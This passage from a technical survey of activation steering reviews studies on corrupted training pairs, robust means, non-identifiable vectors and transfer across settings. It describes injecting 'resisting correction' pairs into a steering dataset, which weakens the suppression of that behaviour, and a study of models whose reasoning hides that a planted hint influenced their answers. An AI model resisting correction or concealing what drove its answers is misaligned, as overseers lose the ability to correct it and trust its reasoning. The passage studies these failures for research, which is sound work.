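Mislabelled pairs shrink the mean difference in the same way as the table above shows. Swapping the two texts in a quarter of the pairs reverses the sign of their differences and halves the mean. A low cosine can therefore mean either that the behaviour has no single direction or that the data is wrong. To find out which, the researcher can reread the pairs whose differences point most strongly against the vector. If those pairs are labelled correctly, the behaviour has no single direction.

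*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much bad data a steering vector can tolerate. It tests six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each behaviour has 800 training pairs, which are corrupted in three ways. If ε is the share of bad pairs, v is the clean vector and u is the vector for some other behaviour, simple averaging predicts the following.

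| Bad pairs | Resulting vector | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters on both sides | (1 − ε)v | 0.8v | 0.6v |
| Positive and negative texts swapped | (1 − 2ε)v | 0.6v | 0.2v |
| Pairs for another behaviour | (1 − ε)v + εu | 0.8v + 0.2u | 0.6v + 0.4u |

In the experiments, random text and swapped labels mostly shortened the vector and barely changed its direction. Random text had little effect on steering in most cases, even at 40%, but swapped labels did serious damage once they exceeded about 20% of the pairs. The team held the steering strength α fixed, however, and points out that retuning it would undo most of this harm. If a larger α restores the effect, the vector was too short; otherwise its direction is wrong.

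Mixing in pairs for another behaviour changes the vector's direction, but the change is easy to miss. In one test, the target was cooperating with other AI systems and the injected behaviour was resisting correction. The two clean vectors had a cosine of −0.67, so steering towards the first normally suppresses the second. If the vectors have equal lengths and 30% of the pairs are for the injected behaviour, the corrupted vector still has a cosine of 0.91 with the clean target vector. But its push towards the target falls by half, and its suppression of the injected behaviour falls by about three-quarters. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the target behaviour weakened and the injected one grew stronger, consistent with this calculation. In the two larger models, the injected behaviour did not always increase.

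Scores on a 100-question version of MMLU barely changed, so a general benchmark won't reveal this kind of corruption. The researcher has to test for specific unwanted behaviours. If the data came from several contributors, it also helps to build a vector from each contribution and look for one that points in a different direction from the rest.

The remedy that worked best replaces each of the two ordinary averages with the Lee–Valiant robust mean. This method uses the ordinary average to find the centre of the data, then gives less weight to points far from it. With up to 30% random text, the resulting vector steered as well as one from clean data. The robust mean also recovered nearly all the lost effect when labels were swapped, except when 40% were swapped, and it hardly changed vectors from clean data.

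The robust mean is less reliable when the injected behaviour resembles the target. In one case, it wrongly treated good examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to the injected behaviour. Three other robust estimators did little better than the ordinary average, possibly because activations have more dimensions than the dataset has examples. Increasing the training set to 8,068 examples didn't change the overall results. No robust mean can remove a confound that every example shares, such as a difference in style between true and false texts, because a shared confound doesn't produce outliers.

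### Different vectors have the same effect

Sometimes a researcher rebuilds a vector from new data and gets a different direction that steers equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable. For a weak push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change = αJv

where J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the output scores. Suppose v₀ is a direction that the rest of the model ignores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

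J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the two vectors have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so there are infinitely many such vectors. In the toy model, if the later layers ignored the offset coordinate, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) would steer identically, although their cosine is only 0.32.

The argument explicitly assumes that the model is smooth enough for the approximation to hold, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering has some effect on the output. It also needs at least one direction that the model ignores, which is harder to establish. J changes with the prompt, so v₀ would have to lie in the ignored set for every prompt, and the proof doesn't show that it does.

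Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the ignored set from the directions in which activations hardly vary over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, however many the model uses. Pushing along a direction with little natural variation may also have a large effect. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between variation and effect.

Their main experiment added a random direction at right angles to v and compared the steered outputs for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Classifiers scored the outputs, and the differences averaged about 0.12 standard deviations on a Llama model and 0.13 on a Qwen model, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. They also compared v with a principal component from the same data. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the outputs differed by at most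 about 0.25 standard deviations.

The outputs were not really the same, however. In a separate test on the Qwen model, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as first adding v had, so the perpendicular vector clearly wasn't in the ignored set. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that it moved the scores only about 0.7 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v changes the activation √2 times as much as adding a perpendicular vector does, so the ratio would be 0.71 if every direction mattered equally. The Llama ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, are somewhat better evidence that the model is less sensitive to some directions.

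*Activation Steering Without Contrastive Pairs* then repeats the comparison under distribution shift, building vectors from one set of prompts and testing them on similar prompts, on other topics and in other genres. Most of the differences between v and the perturbed vector stayed small or moderate, and neither the change of topic nor the change of genre caused a sudden breakdown. But on the similar prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 in the main experiment. The paper attributes this to noisier classifier scores. However, noise would normally lower the measure, because it increases the standard deviation by which the difference is divided, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

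*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that different vectors can steer equally well. They built vectors for the same behaviours from the seven prompt formats. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar and positively correlated across behaviours. The thesis adds that the effects on individual questions agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of formats. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore help different inputs, so researchers should compare them input by input before treating them as interchangeable.

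A vector that makes a model more honest is useful for steering, but this doesn't show that the vector represents honesty. That claim needs evidence that distinguishes honesty from other descriptions of the vector, such as its effect on prompts where being honest and conceding a point require different answers. A component shared by many independently built vectors is a better candidate for interpretation than any one of them, provided that their training data doesn't also share a confound.

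### The effect depends on where the vector is tested

If several vectors fail on one test and succeed on another, rebuilding them may be a waste of effort. In July 2026, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, examined this in a setting where models often hide what influenced them. Each multiple-choice question came with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. The team measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the hint, with and without steering. They built vectors in four ways:

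- the difference of means between the model's own responses that mention the hint and those that don't
- the same difference for responses written from a template
- a vector optimised to make the model mention the particular hint
- a vector optimised to make it write one fixed sentence about considering hints in general.

Neither optimised vector needs contrastive pairs. In Gemma 3 12B, all four steering vectors raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points on MMLU questions. The difference-of-means vectors raised it by only 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles and 6 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Steering had little consistent effect in two smaller models.

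To separate the influence of the vector from that of the test, the team built a vector in each setting and applied it in every other. They then compared each transferred vector's effect with the effect it had in its original setting and with the effect that the new setting's own vector had there.

| What varied | Correlation with the original setting's effect | Correlation with the test setting's effect |
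|---|---|---|
| Type of hint | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Dataset | 0.22 | 0.97 |

The correlations in the last column are somewhat inflated because both effects in each comparison use the same test questions and the same unsteered responses. When the team measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. Much of that drop comes from the smaller samples, so the result for datasets is convincing and the result for hints is less certain. Some vectors had no effect in their own setting but worked in a new one.

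The study doesn't establish why the settings differ. Lack of room for improvement doesn't explain it, since Gemma already mentioned the hint in 62% of its MMLU responses before steering, compared with 47% on GPQA. The team also chose a separate layer for each setting, using probes that had overfitted their training data, so the settings differed in both layer and dataset. However, vectors from different layers had similar effects in the same test setting, which suggests that the layer isn't the main cause.

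The small average gains also combine changes in both directions. With the professor's hint on GPQA, 22% of Gemma's responses began to mention the hint and 16% stopped mentioning it, for a net gain of 6 points. Gemma always output the most likely next token, so a tiny disturbance could change the rest of a response. The four vectors tested did not include a random vector of the same length. Adding that control would show how much of the change comes from disturbance alone, and whether the four methods agree because they found the same behaviour. On MMLU the gain looks more meaningful, because the share of hint-following answers that did not mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%, while the model followed hints only slightly more often.

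### Which tests work without pairs

Most of these tests examine the steered model's answers, so they don't depend on how the intervention was built. The exceptions are the tests that use the training activations.

| Test | What it requires | Use without matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-rule transfer | Tasks with the same answer labels that the model already does well | Any method, if the answers have fixed labels |
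| Share of inputs moved the wrong way | A score for each test prompt, with and without steering | Any method |
| Agreement between individual differences | A partner for each activation | Only where the method supplies one, such as the same text run through two versions of the model |
| Separation along the vector (d′) | Texts with and without the behaviour | Unpaired sets, or any fixed vector once someone has collected such texts |
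| Robust mean | Many examples, most of them sound | Unpaired sets and averaged positive-only data |
| Comparison with a second vector | Another dataset, example or random starting point | Any fixed vector |
| Transfer between settings | At least two settings for building and two for testing | Any method that can be rebuilt in each setting |

The agreement test can be misleading with unpaired data. Pairing the texts at random leaves the difference of means unchanged but adds every difference in topic and length to the individual comparisons, so the cosines will be low even for a behaviour that is easy to steer. Measuring separation along the vector avoids this problem because it compares the two sets as groups. The robust mean doesn't need pairs either, and Anderson and colleagues found that applying it to each group separately usually worked better than applying it to the paired differences.

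A vector optimised on one example has no larger training set to inspect, and no good examples to outweigh a bad one. Researchers can usefully check it by optimising again from another example and counting how many new prompts the vector steers in the wrong direction. If a network steers from a written description, they can reword the description instead of rebuilding the network. If two phrasings of the same request change the model's behaviour on different inputs, the problem may be how the network processes descriptions, which collecting more test questions won't fix.
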